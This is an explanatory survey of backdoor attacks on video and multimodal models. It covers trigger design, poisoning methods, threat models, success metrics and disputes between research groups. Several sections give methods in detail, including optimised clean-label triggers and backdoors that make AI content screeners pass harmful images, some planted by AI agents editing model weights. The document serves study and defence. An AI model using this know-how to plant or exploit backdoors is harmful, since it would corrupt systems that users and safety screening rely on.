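# Backdoor attacks on video and multimodal models

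## How backdoors in video and multimodal models work and are measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden association between a pattern in the input, called the trigger, and an output that an attacker wants. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to name the human action in a short video, such as playing the violin or shaving. In the training data, 10% of all clips carried a small patch and the attacker's chosen label. The classifier named the right action in 93.95% of ordinary test clips, the same as a classifier trained on clean data, so testing on ordinary video would not have exposed the backdoor. When the patch was added to every frame, the classifier gave the attacker's label to 99.63% of clips from other classes.

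Security researchers first studied backdoors in models that classify still images. Video adds time and usually sound, and multimodal models combine several kinds of input, such as images, sound and text. These additions give an attacker more places to put a trigger, but they also bring processing steps that can destroy it. Published attacks on video now cover classification, object detection and video generation, and *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) extends them to segmentation, the task of outlining an object through a clip. Researchers still disagree on whether a trigger designed for a photograph works on video or must use the time dimension. They also disagree on whether an ordinary fault such as a stutter can serve as a trigger, and whether controlling one input is enough to control a multimodal model's output.

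### The formal definition

Let f be a classifier that assigns each input x a label from a fixed list. The attacker chooses a trigger function G, which returns the same input with the trigger added, and a target class t. From the training set D the attacker picks a subset D_p and replaces every pair (x, y) in it, where y is the correct label, with the pair (G(x), t). The remaining examples, D_c, stay clean. The poisoning rate is the size of D_p divided by the size of D. Training then runs as usual, adjusting the weights of f to minimise the average error over D_c and D_p together. A successful attack produces a model that meets two conditions:

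- f(x) = y on ordinary inputs, as often as an honest model would manage;
- f(G(x)) = t on inputs with the trigger, whatever else they show.

Ordinary training can produce this because the poisoned examples come from many classes and have little in common except the trigger, so responding to the trigger is the easiest way to reduce the error on them.

The patch trigger comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), and later papers still call a patch attack "BadNet". Gu and colleagues explain the idea with two networks. One classifies the input, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. A real attacker cannot add a second network, because the victim chooses the architecture, so the weights of a single network must do both. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in the networks they backdoored. A classifier of handwritten digits had first-layer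 filters dedicated to the trigger, and a traffic-sign detector had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

The definition above describes a poisoned-label attack, in which most of the altered examples end up with false labels. Anyone who watches a violin clip labelled "shaving" can see that the label is wrong. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, which they present as the first work on video backdoors. They added the trigger only to clips already in the target class, so every label stays correct. In the notation above, the attacker draws D_p from examples whose label is already t. The definition of data poisoning in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers both variants.

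Backdoors are harder to implant with clean labels because the content of a target-class clip already predicts its label. The network can learn the label without the trigger, so it may ignore the trigger as irrelevant detail. Zhao and colleagues concluded that image triggers mostly fail on video under these conditions. Hammoud and colleagues dispute this, especially for poisoned-label attacks.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

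An adversarial example also makes a model give a wrong answer, but the attacker doesn't tamper with the model. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two definitions. In an adversarial attack, the model f is fixed, and the attacker searches for a small change σ to the input x, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + σ) differs from f(x). In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger and changes f so that it responds to that trigger.

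Backdoor attackers have the practical advantage of choosing their trigger, whereas attackers using adversarial examples have to find something the model already gets wrong. Gu and colleagues chose a standard yellow Post-it note. They stuck one on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They also argue that a fix for adversarial examples would leave backdoors in place, because adversarial examples exploit bugs in an honestly trained model, while backdoors rely on recognising a particular feature and treating it specially, which is what neural networks are designed to do.

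The boundary between backdoor and adversarial attacks is less clear in some video work. Zhao and colleagues optimise a trigger patch until it pushes a model trained on clean data towards the target class, then use the patch for poisoning. Such a patch may have some effect even on a model with no backdoor. To measure how much of an attack's success comes from the poisoning, researchers must also run the same triggered inputs through a clean model.

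### Three ways in

**Outsourced training.** Training a large network is expensive, so a user may pay someone else to do it. In the version that Gu and colleagues describe, the user sends the trainer an architecture and a training set, then accepts the finished weights if they reach a required accuracy on examples the user has kept back. A malicious trainer therefore controls the whole of training, including the labels and settings, and can even write the final weights directly. The trainer lacks only the user's private test examples. Hammoud and colleagues adopt this threat model for video, and point out that the trainer also knows how the user's system will select and crop frames. These assumptions favour the attacker more than any others in the field, and the headline figures above depend on them.

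In attacks that use **poisoned training data**, the victim trains the model and the attacker only adds altered examples to the data, for instance by posting videos where someone will collect them. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert a small number of altered videos, knows which architecture the victim will use and has access to the training data, but does not know the rest of the training configuration. Their attacker needs the architecture and the data to train a private copy of the model and optimise the trigger on it. An attacker who uses a fixed patch as the trigger does not need a private copy. A poisoned-label attacker must also get false labels past whoever checks the data, which is hard if the victim does the labelling.

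In a **poisoned component** attack, the victim downloads a ready-made model and builds on it. The attacker controls the published weights but not any later retraining, and so has to guess roughly what the victim will do with them. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives such retraining. They backdoored a detector of American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting model was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. For a model built the same way from a clean detector, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor, which was designed to cause any wrong label, therefore survived, but it was weaker than before the retraining, when the detector classified only 1.3% of triggered American signs correctly. The retraining left the convolutional layers, which contained the trigger-detecting neurons,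 unchanged.

This route matters more for multimodal systems because they are assembled from such parts. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two ways to plant backdoors in models that answer in text about images, neither of which needs the model's original training data. *BadDreamer* (2026) concerns self-driving systems with a video world model, a component that predicts the next moments of a scene for a separate driving module. The attack fine-tunes the world model on clips in which a delivery rider in yellow appears in the observed frames but is missing from the frames to be predicted. The world model learns to forecast a clear road whenever such a rider appears, and the unaltered driving module plans its path from that forecast.

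A model can be given a backdoor without training, although the usual definition says that it acquires one in training. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 edit the weights of published vision-language models directly. With these edits and a barely visible trigger, three models that screen images for harmful content rated 93% to 100% of the relevant images as safe, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Each attack cost less than $30 in model usage. In one of the six pairings of agent and target, the agent's own safety filter stopped the run. Gu and colleagues had allowed for hand-set weights in their threat model nine years earlier, but the attacker no longer needs much skill or a set of poisoned examples.

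### Has it happened?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a backdoor against a deployed video or multimodal model. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no poisoning incident involving self-driving cars in the media or in earlier research.

The nearest real events involve a different kind of tampering. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of language-model files, and later altered the template that wraps each prompt so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes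 malicious code packed with a model, which malware scanners can look for, from conditional behaviour held in the model's weights. Microsoft built a scanner for such behaviour, but has not yet explored how to apply it to multimodal models.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a working backdoor passes the tests a victim would normally run. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) seems to overstate the difficulty of detection when it argues that no scanner can tell a conditional behaviour in the weights from any other capability until the trigger appears. Dabholkar and colleagues report that an AI agent identified every backdoored model in their experiments by inspecting weights alone, with no false alarms, although they had made the backdoors themselves. The number of real systems exposed is also uncertain. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence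 Security* (2023) compared researchers' assumptions with practice and found all six types of attack it examined relevant, but noted that little is known about whether the threat models in the literature are representative.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Most experiments measure clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and it is informative only when compared with the accuracy of a model trained the same way but without the backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, usually measured on inputs from classes other than the target.

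Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips, 100 in each of ten classes. The backdoored model labels 930 of them correctly when no trigger is present, so its clean accuracy is 930/1,000, or 93%. If a model without the backdoor labels 940 correctly, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. To measure attack success, the tester excludes the 100 clips of the target class, adds the trigger to the other 900 and counts how many now receive the target label. If 855 do, the attack success rate is 855/900, or 95%.

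Excluding the target class matters most when an attack is weak. If the trigger had no effect and the tester counted all 1,000 clips, an accurate model would still give the 100 target-class clips the target label, so the attack would score about 10%. With 101 classes, the inflation would shrink to about one point. With two possible outputs, such as "safe" and "unsafe", it could reach 50 points. Dabholkar and colleagues handle this slightly differently, dividing by the number of inputs that did not already produce the attacker's output without the trigger.

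Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy is enough alone. A model that gives every clip the target label has an attack success rate of 100% but, in the example above, a clean accuracy of only 10%. A trigger can also cause errors just by covering part of the image. Gu and colleagues checked for this in a version of their traffic-sign attack that aimed to produce any wrong label. The sticker lowered average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% in a detector without a backdoor and from 86.4% to 1.3% in the backdoored one, so most of the effect came from the backdoor. Many papers don't report how the trigger affects a model without a backdoor.

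Poisoning rates also need careful comparison, because researchers calculate them from different totals. Zhao and colleagues report the share of the target class that is poisoned, for example 30%. In a dataset of 101 equally large classes, that is about 0.3% of the whole dataset. Hammoud and colleagues poison 10% of the whole dataset, which is roughly 34 times as many clips.

### What a video classifier takes in

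A video classifier generally works on a clip, a fixed number of frames selected from the video, and usually on a crop, a rectangle cut from each frame. Hammoud and colleagues use clips of 32 frames and crops of 224 by 224 pixels. At test time, many systems classify several clips and crops of the same video and combine the results.

Cropping and frame sampling can remove a trigger before it reaches the network. A patch in the corner may fall outside the crop. If a system randomly picks 32 frames from a 160-frame video, a trigger confined to one frame has a one-in-five chance of entering the clip. An attacker who trained the model can plan for this, and may be able to submit a video already cut to the right length and size, so nothing is left to sample or crop. A system can prevent this by requiring longer videos.

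Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the input to detect local patterns. A 2D network applies its filters to one frame at a time and needs another mechanism to relate frames to each other. TSM (temporal shift module) passes part of the information between neighbouring frames. Another design extracts features from each frame with a 2D network and feeds them in order to an LSTM, a network built for sequences. A 3D network has filters that also extend over time, so a single filter can respond to movement. I3D, the model attacked most often in this literature, is a 3D network that starts from the weights of a 2D image classifier, stretched along the time axis. Zhao and colleagues attack both I3D and the LSTM design. SlowFast is another 3D network, with one pathway for slowly changing content and one for fast motion. I3D, SlowFast and TSM date from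 2017 to 2019. Transformers, which relate all parts of the input to each other directly, have since outperformed them on large training sets, so results on I3D may not hold for current systems.

Studies often use three datasets. UCF-101 has 101 classes of human action and HMDB-51 has 51. Kinetics-Sounds is a subset of Kinetics-400 limited to actions recognisable by ear, which makes it useful for testing attacks on sound. Without a backdoor, the I3D classifier of Hammoud and colleagues reached 93.95% accuracy on UCF-101, 81.41% on Kinetics-Sounds and 69.59% on HMDB-51, using only the images. Because the datasets differ this much in difficulty, a clean accuracy of 69% is normal on HMDB-51 but would be a warning sign on UCF-101.

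### Models with more than one input

An audiovisual classifier typically has one network for the frames and another for the sound, which it first converts into a spectrogram, an image of how loud each frequency is over time. The designer chooses where to combine the two networks.

With early fusion, the system joins the features from both networks into one vector, and a single classifier predicts the label from it. With late fusion, each network scores every label separately and the system combines the scores, in the simplest case by adding them. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger only in the video, and the video network gives the target class 9 points and the true class 1. If the sound network gives the true class 6 points and the target class none, the attack succeeds by 9 points to 7. If the sound network gives the true class 9 points instead, the attack fails by 9 to 10. In early fusion,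 training instead determines how much weight each part of the joint vector gets, and Hammoud and colleagues found that this makes a large difference to an attacker with access to one modality.

Current models that answer in text about images have a different structure. A vision encoder, usually trained beforehand, splits the image into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers describing its content. A connector, which is a comparatively small network, converts these features into vision tokens that the language model can process like words. The language model takes the vision tokens together with the tokens of the text prompt and generates a reply. LLaVA and Gemma 3 use connectors that project the image features into the language model's vector space, while BLIP-2 uses a small transformer to extract relevant information from the image features. For video, such models commonly encode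 a selection of frames.

The definition of a backdoor carries over with two changes. The input x is now an image-prompt pair, and the target is a set of acceptable outputs instead of a single label, because the model can word the same answer in many ways. The trigger may be in the image, the prompt or both, and the attacker may tamper with the encoder, the connector or the language model. In many applications, such as screening uploads for harmful content, the operator writes the prompt and outsiders supply only the images. An attacker must then put the trigger in the image, and it must work with any prompt.

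## The case that video models resist image triggers

Zhao and colleagues argue that attacks designed for images mostly fail on video, and that an attacker needs a trigger made for video. They name four conditions under which an image attack is likely to fail: input with more dimensions, such as video; high-resolution images or frames; a "sparse" dataset, with many classes and few examples in each; and poisoned examples that keep their correct labels. A clean-label attack on UCF-101 meets all four.

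Zhao and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison across five datasets. In each dataset, they applied a clean-label image attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) to 30% of the target class, with a trigger covering 1% of the image area.

| Dataset | Input | Conditions met, besides correct labels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, 10 classes | none | 78.2% |
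| CIFAR-100 | photographs, 100 classes | sparse | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | photographs, 10 classes | high resolution | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | video, 10 classes | video | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | video, 101 classes | all three | 1.1% |

CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the high-resolution inputs measure 224 by 224. UCF-10 is ten randomly chosen classes from UCF-101. Each condition alone lowers the attack's success rate, and together they almost eliminate it.

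Later work on photographs supports the point about resolution. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the same attack on ten classes of larger photographs. It succeeded on only 15% of triggered images, although they had poisoned about half the target class (5% of the whole dataset). However, they retrained the model for only one pass over the data, which gave it little time to learn a trigger.

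### Why a correct label hides the trigger

Training changes a network's weights most when errors are large. If a violin clip containing the trigger is labelled "shaving", the error stays large until the network responds to the trigger. If the trigger is instead added to a clip of someone shaving, the error is small once the network recognises the razor and the face, so training does little to link the trigger with the label.

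Turner and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by adding an ordinary patch only to images of the target class. Even when they poisoned a quarter of that class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks with changed and correct labels by putting a patch on 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attack succeeded on 88.12% of triggered images with changed labels and on 2.60% with correct labels.

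Turner and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They altered each image to increase the error of a separately trained model, but kept the change small enough that a person would still agree with the label. With 75 such images, their attack exceeded 50% success for half of the target classes. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the backdoored model's error on them stayed high throughout training, so the model was classifying those images by the trigger and had not learned their content.

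This is the attack that reached 1.1% on UCF-101. Hiding the original content was evidently not enough there.

### A trigger optimised against a clean model

Zhao and colleagues keep the idea of weakening the content, but they replace the arbitrary patch with one that already resembles the target class to a neural network. The attacker first trains a model on clean data. Let x be a clip from any class other than the target class t, m a mask marking the corner where the trigger will go, and τ the pattern to put there. The triggered clip is then

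x̃ = (1 − m) · x + m · τ

so the pattern replaces the pixels inside the mask and leaves the others alone. If p_t(x̃) is the probability that the clean model gives to the target class, the attacker looks for the pattern that minimises

the sum of −log p_t(x̃) over the clips from all other classes.

This sum is small when the clean model confidently assigns the triggered clips to the target class. The search starts from random pixels in the bottom right corner. At each step, it applies the current pattern to a random batch of clips and adjusts the pixels to reduce the sum. Because a single pattern has to work on many different clips, the search favours features that the model associates with the target class in general. This makes it easier for the network to learn to connect the trigger with the label when the victim later trains on the poisoned data.

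The second part of the attack prepares the target-class clips that will carry the trigger. The attacker adds a perturbation η, in which no pixel value changes by more than a small limit ε. Zhao and colleagues try two versions:

- The *uniform* perturbation pushes the clean model's output towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that the clip no longer strongly resembles any of them.
- The *targeted* perturbation increases the model's error on the correct label, and often makes the model confident that the clip belongs to a different class.

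Both leave the clip looking right to a person but make its real action weaker evidence for the label. The attacker needs the perturbation only during training and adds just the trigger at test time.

With the same trigger size and the same share of the target class poisoned as before, this attack succeeded against an I3D network on 82.2% of triggered UCF-101 clips. The target class was "applying eye makeup", the first alphabetically. Zhao and colleagues also tried ten different target classes and found that success varied by class, so 82.2% is not a general success rate for the method.

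Most of the improvement must come from the trigger, since the attack that scored 1.1% also used perturbations. An ablation, in which Zhao and colleagues swapped parts of the attack to see which ones mattered, supports this. Success stayed between 0% and about 4% with a fixed patch or with random patterns that differed from frame to frame, so changing a trigger over time did not by itself help in this setting.

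Attack success rises as the attacker poisons more of the target class, because the network sees the trigger more often, but then it falls. The perturbation may cause the fall. Once most target-class clips carry it, the network can learn to predict the label from the perturbation instead of the trigger. The attack would then fail on test clips, which contain the trigger but not the perturbation. This doesn't always happen. When Turner and colleagues perturbed and poisoned every image of the target class, their model came to rely entirely on the trigger and misclassified all clean images of that class. The poor accuracy on that class would have exposed the attack.

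### Is video the cause?

Each change of dataset in the table above brings other changes with it, although the table seems to change one condition at a time until the last row. The image tests used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and the video tests used I3D. The number of poisoned examples also varied widely. Thirty percent of a CIFAR-10 class is 1,500 images. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 13,320 clips in UCF-101, or about 132 per class, so 30% of a class is at most 40 clips. UCF-10 has equally small classes, with fewer clips than the 500 training images per class in CIFAR-100, yet only CIFAR-100 counts as sparse.

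The biggest drop in the table is between two video datasets, from 47.2% on UCF-10 to 1.1% on UCF-101. The attack also did better on UCF-10 than on the high-resolution photographs of VOC2012-10. The time dimension is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. The number of poisoned clips is also unlikely to be the main reason, because it is roughly the same in UCF-10 and UCF-101. Those two datasets differ in resolution and number of classes, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

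A clean-label attacker, who must keep labels correct, can alter only the target class, which is a tenth of a dataset with ten equal classes but a hundredth of one with a hundred. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this limit can weaken an attack. On CIFAR-100, a plain patch on randomly chosen target-class images succeeded 7.49% of the time when the attacker poisoned 0.2% of the whole dataset, and 51.49% of the time at 0.5%, which is already half the target class.

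Every row of the table uses correct labels, the fourth condition, so we can't tell from the comparison how much they contribute. Hammoud and colleagues object that Zhao and colleagues tested visible patches only with correct labels. When Hammoud's group changed the labels, its static patch almost always succeeded on UCF-101, though with far more poisoned data.

The result also rests on one image attack, whose strength depends heavily on its settings. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), the attack of Turner and colleagues scores 23% or 96% on CIFAR-10, depending on its configuration. Wu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a plain patch and raised the attack's success rate from 37.24% to 82.13% by choosing images that are hard for a model to classify instead of random ones. Zhao and colleagues pick theirs at random. A better-tuned image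 attack might have done considerably better than 1.1% on UCF-101, although it would need a very large improvement to reach 82.2%.

Some of the 82.2% may also come from the optimised trigger's effect on a clean model rather than from the poisoning. Luo and colleagues measured this effect for their optimised triggers on photographs. In one configuration, the triggers sent 41.4% of images to the target class in a clean model and 98.98% in the backdoored one, so poisoning accounted for a little over half of the apparent success. Luo and colleagues generate a separate pattern for each image and spread it over the whole picture, so poisoning's share could be larger or smaller for the video trigger.

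Triggers that don't exploit a clean model avoid this ambiguity. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests clean-label triggers that alter the timing of events recorded by an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness instead of taking full frames. On a dataset of handwritten digits, these triggers had almost no effect on a clean model but a large effect on a poisoned one. So a network can learn a trigger from correctly labelled recordings even if the trigger didn't already resemble the target class, at least on a task this simple.

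### What the attacker has to know

The optimised trigger requires the attacker to have the training data and know the victim's architecture. Li and colleagues call access to the clean training set impractical, though their own attacker also has access to the training set and may change labels. Their attacker does not need to know the architecture.

The objection is more serious for some data sources than for others. An attacker who plans to poison a public benchmark can download it, but one who uploads a few videos to a site, hoping that a company will collect them, usually can't see the rest of the company's data.

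Research on photographs suggests that optimised triggers can work with much less information. Turner and colleagues tested an attacker who prepared the perturbations with a different dataset and a dissimilar architecture. This weakened the attack, but it still clearly outperformed the plain clean-label patch. Zeng and colleagues optimised the trigger itself, using only images of the target class and public images of a similar kind with no classes in common with the victim's data. They searched for a pattern that makes a substitute model more confident about images already in the target class, so the pattern depends mostly on what that class looks like and less on the other classes or the exact architecture.

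On CIFAR-10, with the same 25 poisoned images as in the patch comparison, this trigger succeeded 97.36% of the time. A harder test used about 150 face photographs of each of 83 people, at 224 by 224 pixels. Poisoning three photographs gave a success rate of 99.89%. This experiment meets every condition on Zhao and colleagues' list except video, and it supports their view that the right trigger can overcome the other three. However, Zeng and colleagues made the trigger three times stronger at test time than in training, arguing that people inspect training data more carefully than live inputs. *DFB* (2023) needs no training data and assumes only that the attacker knows the target class. These results are all for photographs, so a video attacker may still need more.

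Two figures reported by Zhao and colleagues make their attack appear to change even less of the data than it does. They give the area of a 16-pixel-wide trigger as 0.005% of the frame, but a 16-by-16 square covers 256 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 frame, or about 0.5%. They also mention a poisoning rate of 0.001% of the dataset, which for UCF-101 would be about an eighth of one clip. Both numbers are probably fractions mistakenly written with a percent sign. If so, the poisoning rate is 0.1%, or about 13 clips, roughly a tenth of an average class.

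## The case that image triggers carry over to video

Zhao and colleagues never changed a label, so their results don't show whether an ordinary image trigger works on video when the attacker can relabel clips. Hammoud and colleagues tested this by adding five triggers from research on photographs to the frames of video clips and giving those clips the target label. Nearly every combination of trigger and dataset produced a strong backdoor.

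The design of I3D gives some reason to expect this result. I3D turns an image filter into a video filter by copying its weights across T successive frames and dividing them by T. If a video repeats one still picture, each copy contributes 1/T of the image filter's response, so the total equals its response to that picture. A trigger that looks the same in every frame is like a still picture, so a filter that can detect it in a photograph can also detect it in a clip. The image and video responses are exactly equal only before training on video, which changes the weights.

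### Five triggers in two forms

Hammoud and colleagues extended each trigger to video in two ways. A static trigger is the same in every altered frame, while a dynamic trigger differs from frame to frame.

| Trigger | Static form | What varies in the dynamic form |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | a small patch in the same place in every frame | the position of the patch |
| Blended image (Blend) | one picture mixed faintly into every frame | random noise replaces the picture, with new noise for each frame |
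| Sine pattern (SIG) | stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave | the spacing of the stripes |
| Warping (WaNet) | a slight bending of the image, identical in every frame | the direction and amount of bending |
| Frequency change (FTrojan) | extra strength in one middle and one high frequency | which frequencies get the extra strength |

To add the frequency trigger, the attacker uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each frame as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, then strengthens a few of the patterns and converts the result back to pixels. This spreads a very small change over the whole frame, whereas a patch makes a large change in one corner.

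In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the whole dataset, used the first class as the target and put the trigger in all 32 frames of each poisoned clip. The victim network was I3D. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Trigger | Form | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.95 / – | 69.59 / – | 81.41 / – |
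| Patch | static | 93.95 / 99.63 | 69.35 / 98.89 | 82.97 / 99.09 |
| Patch | dynamic | 94.11 / 99.97 | 69.08 / 99.54 | 82.25 / 99.74 |
| Blended image | static | 94.29 / 99.26 | 68.37 / 86.73 | 82.12 / 97.54 |
| Blended image | dynamic | 94.21 / 99.44 | 67.03 / 95.95 | 81.67 / 95.79 |
| Sine pattern | static | 93.97 / 99.97 | 68.50 / 99.80 | 82.84 / 99.87 |
| Sine pattern | dynamic | 94.24 / 100.00 | 68.63 / 100.00 | 82.84 / 100.00 |
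| Warping | static | 94.05 / 99.84 | 68.95 / 99.61 | 82.38 / 99.09 |
| Warping | dynamic | 94.29 / 99.79 | 69.22 / 99.80 | 82.25 / 99.61 |
| Frequency change | static | 94.16 / 99.34 | 68.10 / 97.52 | 82.45 / 97.86 |
| Frequency change | dynamic | 94.16 / 99.34 | 67.19 / 98.69 | 82.25 / 95.27 |

Of the 15 static attacks, 14 succeeded more than 97% of the time. The exception was the blended image on HMDB-51, at 86.73%. The static attacks lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on HMDB-51, and none of them lowered it on the other two datasets.

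The results also hold for two other networks. Hammoud and colleagues tested the patch, the sine pattern and the frequency change on UCF-101. These triggers succeeded 99.47%, 99.97% and 98.52% of the time against SlowFast, and 97.78%, 99.47% and 100% of the time against TSM. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the unattacked models. TSM applies 2D filters to single frames, so an image trigger does not need a 3D network to work on video.

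In a separate test, Li and colleagues tried static versions of all five triggers, with changed labels, on SlowFast and UCF-101. They poisoned 20% of the training clips in each class. The sine pattern succeeded on 99.9% of triggered clips, the blended image on 99.4%, the patch on 98.6%, the warping on 95.3% and the frequency change on 83.4%. The frequency change also lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 76.6%, a drop that a careful user might notice. Li's group adjusted the triggers to make the attacks effective, so their test shows that image triggers can work on video, but not that every version will. They accept that such attacks are effective, but object that people can see some of the triggers and that existing defences can catch them.

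### Does varying the trigger help?

Hammoud and colleagues state that the dynamic form almost always improves both clean accuracy and attack success, but their figures support only the claim about attack success. Comparing the two forms of each trigger on each dataset gives 15 pairs. The dynamic form had a higher attack success rate in 11 pairs, a lower rate in three, and the same rate in one. Its clean accuracy was higher in only five pairs, lower in eight, and the same in two. Both measures improved in four pairs.

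Most of the differences are also tiny. The dynamic form raised attack success by 0.6 points on average, but the average change is slightly below zero without the blended image on HMDB-51, which gained 9.2 points. The blended image is also the least suitable trigger for this comparison because its dynamic version replaces a picture with noise, so the gain could come from the noise rather than from the variation between frames.

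Ordinary variation between training runs could explain many of the other differences. On Kinetics-Sounds, every backdoored model had higher clean accuracy than the clean model, by up to 1.6 points. A backdoor is unlikely to make a classifier better at its normal task, so two training runs can probably differ by a point or more by chance. Hammoud's group gives a single figure for each setting and does not report how much results vary between runs.

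Hammoud and colleagues presented the work again in 2024, at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR. The supplement to the workshop version adds 30 comparisons between static and dynamic triggers on UCF-101 and Kinetics-Sounds. Only 1, 8 or 16 frames of each poisoned clip carried the trigger. Dynamic triggers had a higher attack success rate in 13 comparisons and a lower one in 16, with one tie. Clean accuracy was higher with dynamic triggers in ten comparisons and lower in 18. The general advantage of dynamic triggers therefore disappears when the attacker alters fewer frames.

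For some triggers, the difference between the static and dynamic forms can be large, in either direction. With eight altered frames on UCF-101, the static frequency change succeeded on 3.75% of triggered clips and the dynamic one on 96.33%. With one altered frame on Kinetics-Sounds, the blended image's success rate fell from 49.09% in the static form to 4.66% in the dynamic form, and the sine pattern's fell from 88.93% to 69.17%. The trigger can't vary between frames when a clip has only one altered frame, so the dynamic form presumably means only that different clips carry different versions of the trigger, and the network has to learn more patterns from the same number of examples.

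Even in the dynamic form, each altered frame contains a complete trigger that an image classifier could learn, so these comparisons do not test whether a backdoor can depend on how frames change over time.

### How many frames need the trigger?

In the main experiments, the attacker added the trigger after the system had selected its frames, so every frame that reached the network carried it. An attacker who has to submit a full-length video can't count on this, because the system may skip the altered frames.

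If an attacker alters k frames of a video with N frames, and the system picks n of the N frames at random, an average of k × n / N altered frames reach the network. If the system picks 32 frames from 160 and the attacker has altered eight, the average is 1.6, and there is about a 16% chance that none reaches the network. If the system takes every fifth frame, any five consecutive altered frames include exactly one that it selects. So an attacker who alters a short stretch of video should expect only one or two triggered frames in the clip, and needs a backdoor that responds to so few.

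The table gives the workshop supplement's attack success rates, in percent, for static triggers on UCF-101 and then Kinetics-Sounds. The trigger appeared in the same number of frames in training and testing. The last column repeats the main results.

| Trigger | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | All 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.62 / 83.03 | 99.58 / 98.64 | 99.68 / 99.16 | 99.63 / 99.09 |
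| Blended image | 65.15 / 49.09 | 96.25 / 91.97 | 98.57 / 96.63 | 99.26 / 97.54 |
| Sine pattern | 95.27 / 88.93 | 99.58 / 96.44 | 99.95 / 98.70 | 99.97 / 99.87 |
| Warping | 69.84 / 17.81 | 94.90 / 90.16 | 98.36 / 92.42 | 99.84 / 99.09 |
| Frequency change | 3.52 / 5.25 | 3.75 / 5.76 | 95.00 / 5.95 | 99.34 / 97.86 |

The patch and the sine pattern still work well in a single frame, but on Kinetics-Sounds the frequency change fails with 16 frames and succeeds 97.86% of the time with 32. The network seems to need a minimum amount of this faint signal to learn the trigger. The 4% to 6% success rate that remains when the attack fails is probably a side effect of the changed labels. A tenth of the training clips carry the target label for no visible reason, so a network that has not learned the trigger may still sometimes give that label by mistake.

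In another experiment on UCF-101, Hammoud and colleagues trained models on poisoned clips with 1, 8, 16, 32 or a random number of triggered frames, then tested each model on clips with 1, 8, 16 and 32. Training on a single triggered frame gave the best results across the test conditions. They attribute this to training for the worst case, in which sampling leaves only one triggered frame in the clip.

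A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose the network averages its evidence for the target class over 32 frames and chooses that class if the average is above 1. If all 32 frames carry the trigger in training, the network only has to learn to produce evidence of just over 1 for each triggered frame. A test clip with one triggered frame then has an average of about 1/32, which is too low. But if only one frame carries the trigger in training, the network must learn to produce evidence of more than 32 for that frame. More triggered frames in a test clip only raise the average.

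This method depends on a trigger that the network can learn from one frame, so it would probably fail for the frequency change. It may also slightly lower clean accuracy. On UCF-101, models trained with a single static triggered frame scored 0.7 to 1.8 points below the clean model on clean accuracy, while training with 32 triggered frames caused no drop. Neither approach lowered clean accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds.

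Two results from other groups suggest how much a system's own processing can weaken an attack. Li and colleagues put their trigger, which spans the whole clip, into 32 frames and then let the system select 16. Their attack still succeeded on 96.36% of triggered UCF-101 clips, against 96.9% without this step. Zhao and colleagues trained their victim network with random frame sampling, cropping and rotation, which reduced the success rate of their optimised patch from 82.2% to 56.3%. They did not report how much of the drop came from each of the three.

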